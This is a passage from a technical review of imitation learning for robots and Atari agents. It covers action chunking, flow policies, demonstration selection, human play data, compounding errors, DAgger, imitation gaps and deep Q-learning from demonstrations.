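| Space Invaders | 125 | 144 | 156 |
| Q*bert | 146 | 545 | 162 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 250 | 418 | 211 |
| Video Pinball | 8,823 | 17,775 | 30,368 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 7 | 36 | 0 |

In all five games, agents that imitated only the best human playthroughs outscored agents that imitated all of them. But random play outscored both in two of the games, so training on a large human dataset can be worse than using no data. Stricter selection didn't always help: in Video Pinball, agents trained on the top quarter of playthroughs scored 24,351, more than those trained on the top 5%.

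Hester and colleagues had earlier used a similar algorithm with demonstrations from much stronger players. Their Q*bert dataset was less than a twentieth of the size, but its worst game scored 80,700, nearly twice the best score among the website's visitors. Their agent scored 5,134, more than nine times as much as Kurin and colleagues' best agent. Kurin and colleagues attribute their weaker results to their players' lower and more varied scores.

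### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies handle pauses with action chunking rather than recurrent memory. The network predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the network predicts again. When the arm is just short of the drawer handle, the policy can predict that it will reach the handle, wait nine steps and pull, so it doesn't have to infer from an unchanging image how long the arm has been waiting.

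Lazzati and colleagues found that using chunks of actions instead of single actions raised the success rate across the 90 LIBERO tasks from 69% to 89%. On the wrench task from the robomimic study, chunking raised the rate from 28% to 75%.

They then tested whether the robot has to carry out each chunk as a unit. They used a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. It did even better than chunking on the LIBERO tasks, at 94%, but reached only 52% on the wrench task. So an old observation is often enough to reproduce human timing, though something else helps on the harder wrench task.

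Chunking also helps for reasons that have little to do with people. Lazzati and colleagues found almost no correlation across tasks between how strongly the operators' actions depended on history and how much chunking helped. On several tasks, the current observation predicted the operator's actions about as well as an older one, yet chunking still improved the policy considerably. They offer two other explanations. First, older observations come from before the policy's latest errors have built up. Second, a network that learns to predict each action from many different delays works somewhat like a group of models, whose combined predictions are more reliable than those of any one model.

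To test the second idea, the researchers picked the delay at random at each step. The success rate on the wrench task rose to 72%, close to that of chunking. On a physical arm, with 50 human demonstrations for each of three tasks, random delays matched or beat chunking. Neither explanation requires a human demonstrator, so the popularity of action chunking is weak evidence that human data have a special structure.

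Human timing matters more when the robot records faster. Lazzati and colleagues' main experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps a second. At 50 to 60 steps a second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunking, although grouping actions into blocks of five improved them considerably. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update visually guided movements only 2 to 10 times a second. If so, a log with 50 steps a second would contain 5 to 25 commands for each human decision.

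### Policies that start from noise

Diffusion and flow-based policies can represent several paths without combining a fixed number of bell curves. Both turn random noise into an action in small steps. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), they overlap heavily and differ mainly in details such as how they get from noise to action and how they weight the loss.

To train a flow-based policy, the computer takes a recorded action a and a random value z, and picks a point between them:

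x = t·a + (1 − t)·z, with t between 0 and 1

The network takes x, t and the observation as input and is trained with squared error to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws a new z and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. In the obstacle example, a starting value below zero ends up at −1 and one above zero at +1. The network still learns an average, but only of the directions at each point along the way, and near −1 almost all of them lead left. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes the policy's ability to produce both actions to the random starting value, since a policy without it can produce only one action per observation.

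*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested whether this ability explains the success of such policies. It compared flow-based policies with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, which earlier comparisons had not done. Regression performed about as well on most benchmarks and fell clearly behind on only a few, mainly tasks that need high precision, like hanging the wrench.

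Pan and colleagues also looked directly for separate modes. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and at some positions going left is as good as going right. At those positions, the trained flow policy's actions formed a single cluster. When they replaced each action with the average of 64 samples, success fell only from 97% to 95% on the block task and from 80% to 76% on the wrench task. Averaging would have caused collisions if the policy had been choosing between two sides of an obstacle.

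Pan and colleagues' explanation is that conflicting demonstrations rarely start from the same observation. With a few hundred demonstrations and dozens of measurements in each observation, a person who went left was probably in a slightly different position from one who went right. Regression can learn to use that difference to choose a side. They agree that when the data contain two actions for the same observation, regression predicts an action between the two.

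This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 result, in which predicting a single action lowered performance by 38 points on the two-arm task with mixed operators. The newer networks and action chunks may have made regression better at distinguishing between operators. Pan and colleagues attribute flow policies' remaining advantage to adding noise during training and computing the action in several steps. Their own two-step policy, which doesn't learn a distribution of actions, succeeded on 82.2% of attempts at one group of LIBERO tasks, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression.

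One of their experiments comes close to the matched comparison that robomimic lacks. They replaced the human demonstrations of the wrench task with recordings of a trained policy that always responds to the same observation in the same way. Regression's success rate rose from 58% to 64%, while flow's fell from 78% to 72%. Pan and colleagues stress that flow stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 20 points to 8, so human inconsistency appears to hurt regression. The policy that made the recordings had itself learned from people, so the experiment tests the effect of consistency more than that of human origin.

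### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

If demonstrators vary in skill, the obvious step is to drop the worst recordings. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) treats imperfection as something found in human demonstrations but not in simulated data. But Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, points out that scripted controllers fail too, and that faulty checks can label a robot's failed attempt as a success. Selection therefore matters for both human and synthetic data.

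Bedi tested seven automatic quality scores on a simulated pick-and-place task. The demonstrations came from a script, and Bedi spoiled 40% of them in known ways. Shaky movements and shortened recordings lowered the trained policy's success rate from 72% to 55%, but a filter for statistical outliers brought it back to 71%. These averages come from three training runs that varied widely, but a plausible explanation is that random wobbles tend to cancel out when a policy learns from many demonstrations.

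A wrong action at a decisive moment doesn't cancel out. When the arm dropped the object halfway to the goal in the spoiled demonstrations, the success rate fell from 63% to 36%, and the best filter raised it only to 48%. A score based on smoothness was higher for the faulty demonstrations than for the clean ones, because it measures how the arm moved and not whether it was still holding the object.

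Another approach estimates how each demonstration affects the trained policy. Influence functions approximate how the policy would change if one demonstration were missing, without retraining it each time. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports success rates up to 23.2% higher in simulation and 30.0% higher on real robots than with rival selection methods. CUPID, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's performance when it runs.

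*CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on selected demonstrations beats training on all of them, which is harder than beating a random subset. It used the 300 mixed-skill robomimic demonstrations. On the nut task, a diffusion policy trained on all 300 succeeded 79.7% of the time. Training on the shortest 150 gave 76.5%, clearly better than the 70.7% from a random 150. Training on 225 chosen by CUPID gave 82.0%, but the difference from the full dataset could be due to chance. No selection rule beat the full dataset by a statistically significant margin, though the experiments can't rule out a modest gain.

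Selecting demonstrations for variety worked worse than selecting them at random. Xu and colleagues adapted a measure of how much each demonstration adds to the diversity of the dataset, and kept the top 75. Training on these gave a success rate of 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random 75. The top 75 included 51 demonstrations from less skilled operators and two from the most skilled, probably because clumsy movements are unusual.

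These results differ from the Atari results, where training on the top 5% of games worked better than training on the full dataset every time. A poor player's game may contain almost nothing worth copying, but even the slowest robomimic demonstration ends with the nut on the rod, and discarding it removes an example of how to recover from an awkward position.

Keeping only the shortest three-quarters of the demonstrations made little difference on the nut task when Xu and colleagues ran the final version of the policy 200 times. The policy succeeded 79.5% of the time with this selection and 80.5% with the full dataset. An earlier test with the same training seeds had seemed to show a rise from 76.7% to 86.7%, but it ran each saved version 50 times and reported only the best result.

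Reporting the best of many short tests inflates scores. Suppose a policy has 40 saved versions, each with a true success rate of 80%. If each gets 50 independent trials, the best will score about 91% on average, by luck. Mandlekar and colleagues reported their simulated results this way, using the best of 40 versions of each policy. Luck can't explain gaps as large as the one on the nut task with six operators, where cloning with memory reached 78% and BCQ 14%, but differences of a few points in their tables mean very little.

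## Undirected human play as training data

People can produce useful recordings by controlling a robot without an assigned task. They open drawers, push things around and drop them. The case for human data depends on the assumption that such undirected activity covers a wider range of possible events than other data do. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly with recordings they call play.

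Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, recorded seven hours of play in a simulator. An operator used virtual reality to control a simulated robot arm at a desk with a block, a drawer, a sliding door and three buttons for lights. In one stretch, the operator picks up the block, pushes the door aside with it, drops it in the cabinet and later drops it off the desk.

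Under one definition of play, an operator looks at the current state, thinks of another state they are curious to reach, and chooses one way to reach it. If a ball is next to a cup, the operator might decide to get the ball into the cup, then place, toss or bounce it in.

In undirected play, people choose their own goals, so their actions are deliberate, unlike random exploration. People who see a button, for example, tend to press it. In a task demonstration, someone else has chosen the goal. Play also takes less work to record than demonstrations, because nobody has to reset the scene between attempts, cut the recording into tasks or label them. Some datasets are called "play" even though no person took part. *Expert-Play Contouring Control* (2026), for example, uses the word for a scripted program that heads for random goals.

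### Turning a recording into training examples

Plain behavioural cloning on play data produces a policy that plays, with no way to tell it what to do. Lynch and colleagues get around this with goal relabelling. Like hindsight experience replay, it treats whatever happened as a success at reaching the state that resulted:

1. Cut a short window from anywhere in the recording. Theirs last about 32 steps, or one second.
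2. Treat the last state in the window as the goal, s_g.
3. Train the policy to reproduce each action in the window, given the state at that step and the goal.

For a window of κ steps, the loss is the cloning loss with the goal as an extra input:

L = −(1/κ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g)

If a window begins with the drawer shut and ends with it three centimetres open, its actions are a correct example of how to open the drawer three centimetres, whatever the operator intended. If the operator accidentally drops the block on the floor, the window is an example of how to get the block onto the floor. Three hours of play at 30 steps a second contain about 324,000 overlapping windows that can be used without labels.

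To use the trained policy, someone gives it an observation of the result they want. This works only for requests that a single end state can express, which excludes "open the drawer slowly," as Lynch and colleagues note.

### Several routes to one goal

Two windows can start and end in the same states but take different routes, so goal relabelling still leaves the policy with multimodal data. Lynch and colleagues' full method, Play-LMP (short for play-supervised latent motor plans), adds a plan, z. This is a list of numbers that the system learns to use as a description of the route. Three networks train together:

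- The encoder, q(z|τ), receives the whole window τ and outputs a bell curve over plans.
- The prior, p(z|s_c, s_g), receives only the first state s_c and the goal, and also outputs a bell curve over plans.
- The decoder, π(a|s, s_g, z), is the policy. It receives the current state, the goal and a plan drawn from the encoder's curve.

The loss has two parts:

L = −(1/κ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, s_g, z) + β · KL(q ‖ p)

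The first part rewards the decoder for reproducing the recorded actions. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the encoder's and prior's curves match and grows as they move apart.

In the earlier example of the obstacle, the encoder receives the whole route, so z can record that the route goes left. Given that z, the decoder has only one kind of action to reproduce and does not need to average. The KL term trains the prior to give high probability to the plans that people used between those two states. At test time there is no finished window to encode, so the robot draws a plan from the prior, follows it for 32 steps and draws another.

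If the weight β is too large, training can shrink the KL term to zero by making z the same for every window, which leaves the decoder without a plan. Lynch and colleagues found that a β below 1 prevented this. They also list as a limitation that the prior is a single bell curve, so it has to be broad enough to cover both "left" and "right".

### Play compared with task demonstrations

Lynch and colleagues chose 18 tasks at the same desk, such as opening the drawer, rotating the block and pressing the red button. For comparison, they recorded 100 demonstrations of each task and used behavioral cloning to train a separate policy for each task. All the policies in the table received exact object positions instead of camera images.

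| Training data | Policies | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes of task demonstrations | 18 | 70.3% |
| 30 minutes of play | 1 | 71.8% |
| Up to 3 hours of play | 1 | 85.5% |

A third as much play data therefore worked about as well as the demonstrations. But the comparison favours play in some ways, because each cloned policy learned from only five minutes of data and only the play policy received the desired end state as an input. Pooling data across tasks can't fully explain the result, since Play-LMP also beat a single policy trained on all 1,800 demonstrations. However, the tasks were very short, with demonstrations averaging three seconds, and the policies were tested at the desk where the operator had played.

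Play also made the policies more robust. When the researchers moved the gripper's starting position by up to 40 centimetres, the success rate of the cloned policies fell quickly, while that of the play policies fell less. Demonstrations of a task tend to start from similar positions, but each stretch of play starts wherever the last one ended.

In some runs, the play policy tried again after failing. In one, it took three attempts to close the sliding door, and in another it knocked the block over and then picked it up. Lynch and colleagues saw no such behaviour in policies trained only on demonstrations, though they report examples and not a count. They offer the plausible explanation that an operator at play who drops a block often picks it straight back up, and a demonstration dataset would leave that episode out.

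### Play with a real toy kitchen

In *From Play to Policy*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to a physical robot arm. Volunteers played with a toy kitchen for about four and a half hours. The researchers told them which objects they could use, and that the pot could go only on the left stove or in the sink, but gave them no tasks.

Their policy, the Conditional Behavior Transformer, takes recent camera images and images of the desired future as input. Unlike Play-LMP, it handles multiple routes by first sorting all recorded actions into groups with a clustering algorithm. The network then predicts a probability for each group and a small correction to the group's typical action, so it can choose "left" or "right" without averaging them. The table compares this policy with a version that lacks the groups and one that receives no goal.

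| Task | Full policy | Without action groups | Without a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the oven | 9/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Open the microwave | 7/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 |
| Move the pot to the sink | 5/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Turn a knob | 3/20 | 1/20 | 5/20 |
| Total | 24/50 | 13/50 | 12/50 |

The policy without a goal opened the oven in six of ten attempts, so part of the success on that task probably reflects how often the volunteers opened the oven. The pot task is better evidence that the policy can select a requested behaviour, since neither of the simpler versions moved the pot. The knob tasks failed because the network that processed the images couldn't distinguish which way a knob was turned, a problem unrelated to play.

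The policy was trained on play in one kitchen and didn't cope well with changes to the scene. With two unfamiliar objects present, performance dropped to about two-thirds of its earlier level, and with four or more, the robot completed no tasks.

Cui and colleagues also tested Play-LMP on three simulated benchmarks, where it scored close to zero. They attribute this to the longer tasks, which don't suit a method built around one-second windows. The block-pushing benchmark used data from a hand-written controller, so it isn't a test of human play.

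### Robots that copy human play

Play still takes up a person's time, so Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch (2020), in *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans*, tried to get more training data out of that time. They recorded 32 minutes of human play at the simulated desk and cloned a policy from it without any goals. They then let this policy play for 10 hours in one-minute episodes, each starting from a random moment in the human recording, and trained Play-LMP on the human play and the cloned policy's play combined.

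Average success on the same 18 tasks rose from 65.6% with human play alone to 74.6% with the cloned play added. Adding random actions instead made the policy worse, even though their average size and spread matched those in the human data. The quality of the clone also mattered. When smaller networks generated the 10 hours of play, success fell to between 54% and 60%, below the 65.6% from human play alone.

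More human play would probably have helped more than cloned play did. In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, going from 30 minutes to about three hours of human play raised success by nearly 14 points, compared with 9 points here for 10 hours of cloned play. But cloned play is easier to collect in large amounts, because a robot can run overnight and a simulated one can run in many copies.

### What diversity means in each measurement

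Lynch and colleagues quantified how diverse play is. They described the scene with 11 measurements: the block's position and orientation, how far the door and drawer are open, and how far each button is pressed. They divided each measurement into 10 ranges and counted the different combinations that each dataset reached. In 90 minutes, play reached 4.2 times as many combinations as the task demonstrations and 14.4 times as many as random actions.

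This measure counts arrangements of objects, so a block in a useless spot counts as much as a block in the drawer, and how the arm moved doesn't count. Dinyari and colleagues used the same measure and found that human play reached new combinations 10 to 16 times faster than the cloned policy. They also found that the count was a poor guide to the data's value. When they restarted the cloned policy more often, it reached more combinations, but the policy trained on its data did worse.

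*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) compared human play with play by a robot. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, used an image of the table to generate an instruction, such as dragging a towel across it. A pretrained robot policy then attempted the task. The instructions varied in wording, and unfamiliar wording often produced odd behavior, which the researchers wanted. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision.

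They used the recordings to train a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. The table gives the prediction error for different kinds of events, measured as the visual difference between predicted and real images. They trained each model on six hours of data.

| Event | Human demonstrations | Human play | Robot play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
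| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 |

The three sources are nearly equal on successes, while robot play clearly leads on slides and slips. Yin and colleagues also placed images from each dataset on a two-dimensional map, where similar images lie close together, and had a person label the events. The robot play images spread much more widely and included more missed grasps, collisions and slips. The map is suggestive, but such projections distort distances, and it doesn't provide a count of events.

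The test also favors robot play. Of its 533 clips, 436 came from robot policies, and 122 of those came from π0.5, the model family that generated the play. The test therefore measures how well a dataset covers the ways robots fail. That is the right measure for predicting robot failures, but it doesn't show that human play is less varied. When Yin and colleagues used the world models to estimate the success rates of 18 policies, the model trained on human play did worst, behind even the one trained on demonstrations. They suggest that variety in the training data can hurt when it doesn't match what policies do.

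Human play is more diverse than task demonstrations or random actions, but not more diverse than data from a capable robot policy that makes its own kinds of mistakes. That policy, however, had itself learned from human demonstrations in the DROID dataset.

*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly relies on human play to train a robot hand with 22 joints to turn a cube to any requested orientation. In the simulated version, a person played with the cube for about 15 minutes, and a policy trained to imitate this play then collected more data by itself. A world model was trained on the resulting data. To reach a goal, the system draws 1,024 short action sequences from the play policy, uses the world model to predict where each would leave the cube, carries out the first part of the best one and repeats.

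Each of the 128 simulated trials began more than 90 degrees from the goal. The play policy alone got within 23 degrees (0.4 radians) of the goal in 15.6% of trials. Cloning with goal relabelling, on the same data, reached 25.8%, and planning with the world model reached 72.7%. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm reached 86.7% but needed 344 million frames of practice, compared with 701,000.

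On the physical hand, He and colleagues compared the play policy with random motion that turned the cube at the same average speed. The random motion came within 0.4 radians in 6.3% of trials, the play policy in 20.9% and planning in 68.6%. This is good evidence that human play contributes useful movements and not just motion, although they call the hardware results provisional in their conclusion. They report a 69.6% real-world gain over cloning with relabelled goals in the abstract, but they didn't run the cloned policy on the hardware, and the figure matches the relative gain in simulation at a looser threshold.

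PlayPolicy (He et al.) uses another measure of diversity, the coverage of cube orientations and of transitions between them. The paper compares two policies cloned from the human play, a network that outputs a single action and a diffusion policy. They matched held-out human actions about equally well. When run, the single-action network covered 87.6% of possible orientations and the diffusion policy covered 98.8%. The gap was much larger for transitions, at 55.4% and 84.2%. Transitions matter because a planner needs several ways out of its current position.

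### Coverage of failures and purposeful behaviour

A world model needs failures in its training data. Yin and colleagues found that models trained on human data often predicted a successful grasp when the real robot had missed. A policy trained inside such a model can learn to exploit these errors. Training policies inside the model built from robot play raised their real-world success rates by up to 65%, while training them inside the model built from demonstrations helped less and sometimes lowered those rates.

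People don't have to supply these failures. *WorldGuide* (2026) generates them in a simulator by adding noise to the controls and misplacing objects, and collects others from half-trained policies. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) trains a world model on simulated failures, and 45% of the training data relates to failure.

A policy that copies actions needs purposeful behaviour rather than undirected play. In *Tether* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot practised six tasks with a toy pineapple and a bowl, starting from 10 human demonstrations of each. A program adjusted a recorded path to fit the current scene, while a vision-language model chose the next task and judged the result. In 26 hours, the robot succeeded in 1,085 of 1,946 attempts, with five brief human interventions.

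Liang and colleagues discarded the failed attempts and trained policies on the successful ones. They call this process play, but the goals came from a fixed list of tasks. The policies did about as well as ones trained on equal numbers of human demonstrations, and slightly better on average. This result is strong evidence that a small initial set of human data can replace a large human dataset for simple tasks. But the survey *Physical AI* cites a study in which, for some tasks, a few extra human demonstrations helped more than many autonomous episodes.

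*ForceWAM* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two needs, on tasks where a robot has to control how hard it presses. For each type of task, people recorded 200 successful demonstrations and 200 episodes of play, in which they pressed, slid and released without trying to complete anything. The researchers trained their own system, ForceWAM, on the play data as well, and did the same with ImplicitRDP, a policy that maps observations directly to actions.

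| Task | ForceWAM, no play | ForceWAM, with play | ImplicitRDP, no play | ImplicitRDP, with play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide at a steady force | 40% | 85% | 20% | 10% |
| Flip a box | 75% | 95% | 45% | 25% |
| Flip a box while someone pushes it | 65% | 85% | 25% | 10% |
| Put a ring on a pole | 75% | 90% | 55% | 30% |

Each evaluation run had only 20 trials per task, but the direction of the effect is the same in every row. ForceWAM uses two networks. One learns only from the demonstrations and predicts the images and contact forces that a successful attempt would produce next. The other learns from both datasets which actions produce a given change in images and forces. Play is useful to the second network because every press correctly shows what that action does. ImplicitRDP doesn't separate the two kinds of learning, so it trains on the play actions as if they were ways to do the task.

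Goal relabelling works for the same reason. Lynch and colleagues' policy also received the outcome of each stretch of play as an input, so an aimless push was never used as an example of opening a drawer. Neither method needs a human player, as long as the recording contains the actions and their outcomes. A program that presses and slides could supply the same kind of example, if its movements produce the contacts that the task requires.

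## Where copying people fails, and how reinforcement learning corrects it

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on situations that people got into, but when the policy acts, its own small mistakes lead it into situations less and less like those. Cloning can also fail when the person could see something that the agent can't, and even a perfect clone is only as good as the person it copies. For these reasons, many current robot systems start from human data and then improve by reinforcement learning.

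### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. If it recovered from each mistake immediately, an attempt of T steps would contain εT bad steps on average. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is one bad step per attempt.

But a mistake may put the arm somewhere that no demonstrator ever went. In the worst case the policy never gets back on track, so a mistake at step t spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, which gives

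extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε(T − t + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The bound grows with the square of T, and researchers usually shorten it to εT². For the same numbers, the full sum gives 50.5 bad steps and the short form gives 100, which is every step of the attempt. The exact expected number of bad steps in this worst case is about 37. By coincidence, a policy that copies 99% of actions correctly may also get through all 100 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of its attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰).

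*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can consult the expert while it learns. In a state that the demonstrations missed, the learner has no information about where its actions lead, and the proof uses an environment where this does the most harm. Many real tasks are less severe, because a robot arm that drifts two millimetres off course can often correct itself.

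### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects demonstrations for the situations that the learner actually reaches:

1. Clone a policy from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record what it observes.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have taken at each recorded moment.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat.

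With DAgger, if the arm tends to end up too far left of the can, the dataset soon contains examples of what to do there. If the policy learns to recover from any mistake within u steps, and makes about εT mistakes per attempt, it takes at most about uεT extra bad steps. With u = 5, that is 5 bad steps instead of 37. If recovery takes the rest of the attempt, u is as large as T and the bound goes back to εT², so DAgger doesn't contradict the 2020 proof. Here ε also includes mistakes in the awkward situations the learner gets itself into, where it may be harder to predict what the person would do.

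People find it difficult to name the right gripper movement from a recorded image, so robot researchers often use a variant of DAgger called HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over by teleoperation when it does badly. The takeovers become new training examples. Hester and colleagues point out that DAgger requires the expert to be available throughout training, and that the learner can never improve on the expert. Both limits also apply to HG-DAgger.

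### Errors in continuous movements

The calculation above treats each action as right or wrong. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot arm's commands are continuous numbers, and a learned policy almost never outputs exactly the demonstrated command. Its success depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes 14 millimetres after 100 steps.

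Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where disturbances would die out if the policy did nothing. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise one system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't copy the expert, and a policy that copies the expert well will make errors grow in one of them.

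The result holds for policies that respond smoothly to the current observation and are either deterministic or add the same random noise everywhere. It applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning, if the data come only from the expert. Imitation works much better with a limited set of discrete actions, because the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows at most polynomially with task length. In some cases, training with the −log π(a|o) loss removes the dependence on length altogether.

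Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of these difficult systems. Ordinary cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and carrying out four or eight actions at a time helped further. The expert always responds to a given state in the same way, so the improvement did not come from representing several strategies. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that representing several strategies explains little of the success of flow-based policies.

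Another remedy is to spread the demonstrations more widely. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behavior cloning avoids the worst errors if the expert's trajectories cover enough of the area around the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes both action chunks and more exploratory demonstrations. Demonstrations that stray slightly from the ideal path and then recover can therefore be more useful than flawless ones.

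These worst-case results don't predict how often cloning fails in practice. In Mandlekar and colleagues' experiments, for instance, cloning with memory put the can in the bin every time.

### When the person can see more than the agent

An imitation gap arises when the demonstrator and the agent observe different things. Suppose a person drives at 25 metres a second on a clear day, in a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs 62.5 metres to stop. If an agent copies that speed in fog, with sensors that reach only 40 metres, it can't stop for an obstacle that first appears 40 metres away. It would have to slow to 20 metres a second, but the driver in the clear-weather recordings had no reason to slow down.

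Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, first isolated the problem in a small maze. The expert knew where the goal was and went straight to it, while the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent's best policy was to search for the goal, but the expert never searched, so the agent didn't learn to by cloning it. When the expert and the agent had the same view, whether full or partial, cloning quickly reached the best possible return.

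DAgger doesn't necessarily fix this. If the expert can see the goal while labeling the agent's positions in the maze, the labels still lead straight to the goal. The agent needs another source of information, such as a reward, to learn which actions work given only what it can see.

Grislain and colleagues then studied driving, using human trajectories in the Waymax simulator. They trained policies on about 153,000 short scenarios and restricted what the agent could observe. One policy learned by cloning alone. Another combined cloning with a small amount of reinforcement learning, which subtracted one point for each step spent in a collision or off the road. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the agent collided or left the road at least once.

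| What the agent observes | Collision, cloning | Collision, with rewards | Off road, cloning | Off road, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything recorded | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Own position with 3 m of noise | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Up to 6 m away | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Up to 4 m away | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
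| Up to 4 m away, in a 120° cone | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Rewards helped in almost every comparison, but the table is weak evidence that the imitation gap caused the failures. The improvement with a full view is about as large as with most restricted views, and the clone that saw only 6 metres stayed on the road more often than the one with a full view. Reinforcement learning also lets the agent practise in situations it reaches itself, so it would reduce compounding errors even without a gap. Grislain and colleagues note that the full recording still lacks things a human driver perceives, such as traffic sounds, so some gap may remain even with a full view. The experiment can't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of compounding errors.

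With the narrow cone, the agent trained with rewards spent 3.7% of its steps in collisions, compared with 5.7% for cloning, even though it strayed further from the human's path. More generally, the agents trained with rewards braked hard when something came into view, which is sensible for a driver who sees very little, whereas the human drivers had anticipated it and slowed down smoothly.

### No reward for doing better

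Even with identical views and unlimited data, cloning has no reason to surpass the demonstrator. If π_d is the demonstrator's policy, the expected loss is

E[−log π(a|o)] = H(π_d) + KL(π_d ‖ π)

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is, and training can't change it. The KL term is zero only when the policy matches the demonstrator exactly. If operators take eight seconds to insert a plug, a policy that does it in four gets a higher loss than one that copies their hesitation.

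A clone can do slightly better than its demonstrator by leaving out random slips. If a person picks the right action 90% of the time, a policy that always picks the most common action will be right every time. But if most people hesitate at the socket, that policy will hesitate on every attempt. In practice, clones trained on small datasets usually do worse than the people they copy. When Hester and colleagues tested pure imitation on 42 Atari games, it scored below the human demonstrator in all of them.

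### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

Hester and colleagues' own method, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, was an influential early way to combine human examples with rewards. It trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent then normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the value of the next state:

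target = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Demonstrations alone are a poor basis for this, because the estimates for actions that the person never took are arbitrary. The maximum picks out whichever estimate is highest, and training then spreads that error to earlier states. Hester and colleagues prevent this with a large-margin loss, where a_E is the demonstrator's action:

J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

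The margin l is zero for the demonstrator's action and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the demonstrator went left, and the network's estimates are 2.0 for left and 1.5 for right. Adding the margin raises the value for right to 2.3, so the loss is 2.3 − 2.0 = 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the estimate for right is at least 0.8 below the estimate for left. Minimizing this loss makes the demonstrator's action the network's first choice and keeps the estimates for untried actions reasonable.

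Before the agent starts playing, the network trains on the demonstrations for 750,000 rounds. This training uses the large-margin loss, a penalty on large network weights, and two temporal-difference losses. One temporal-difference loss combines a single recorded reward with an estimate of later rewards. The other adds up ten recorded rewards before using an estimate, so that a reward affects the value estimates for earlier steps sooner.

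The agent then starts to play and stores its experience in a replay buffer, a collection of past steps sampled for training. New experience eventually overwrites the agent's old steps but never the demonstrations. Training samples steps more often when the network's prediction was far off, and it gives demonstration steps extra priority. The large-margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, while the temporal-difference losses apply to all steps, so the agent can learn from rewards that another action is better than the demonstrated one.

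One person played each of the 42 games between 3 and 12 times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 steps per game. During the first million steps of practice, an agent given these demonstrations outscored a similar algorithm without them in 41 games. The other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent also beat the person's best score in 14 games, which pure imitation never did.

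However, it fell short of the person's best in the other 28. In Q\*bert it averaged about 21,800 points, four times the score of pure imitation but far below even the person's worst game. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 4,740 points, a record for reinforcement learning at the time, but Salimans and Chen's agent reached 74,500 a year later. In Road Runner, where agents usually find a way of scoring that differs greatly from human play, the demonstrations kept the agent ahead for the first 36 million steps, after which the two algorithms were level.

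None of these losses requires a human demonstrator. Hester and colleagues compare their method with ADET, a similar method that originally used demonstrations from a trained agent, and note that such data are better than human data on most of the games.

### From buttons to a robot arm

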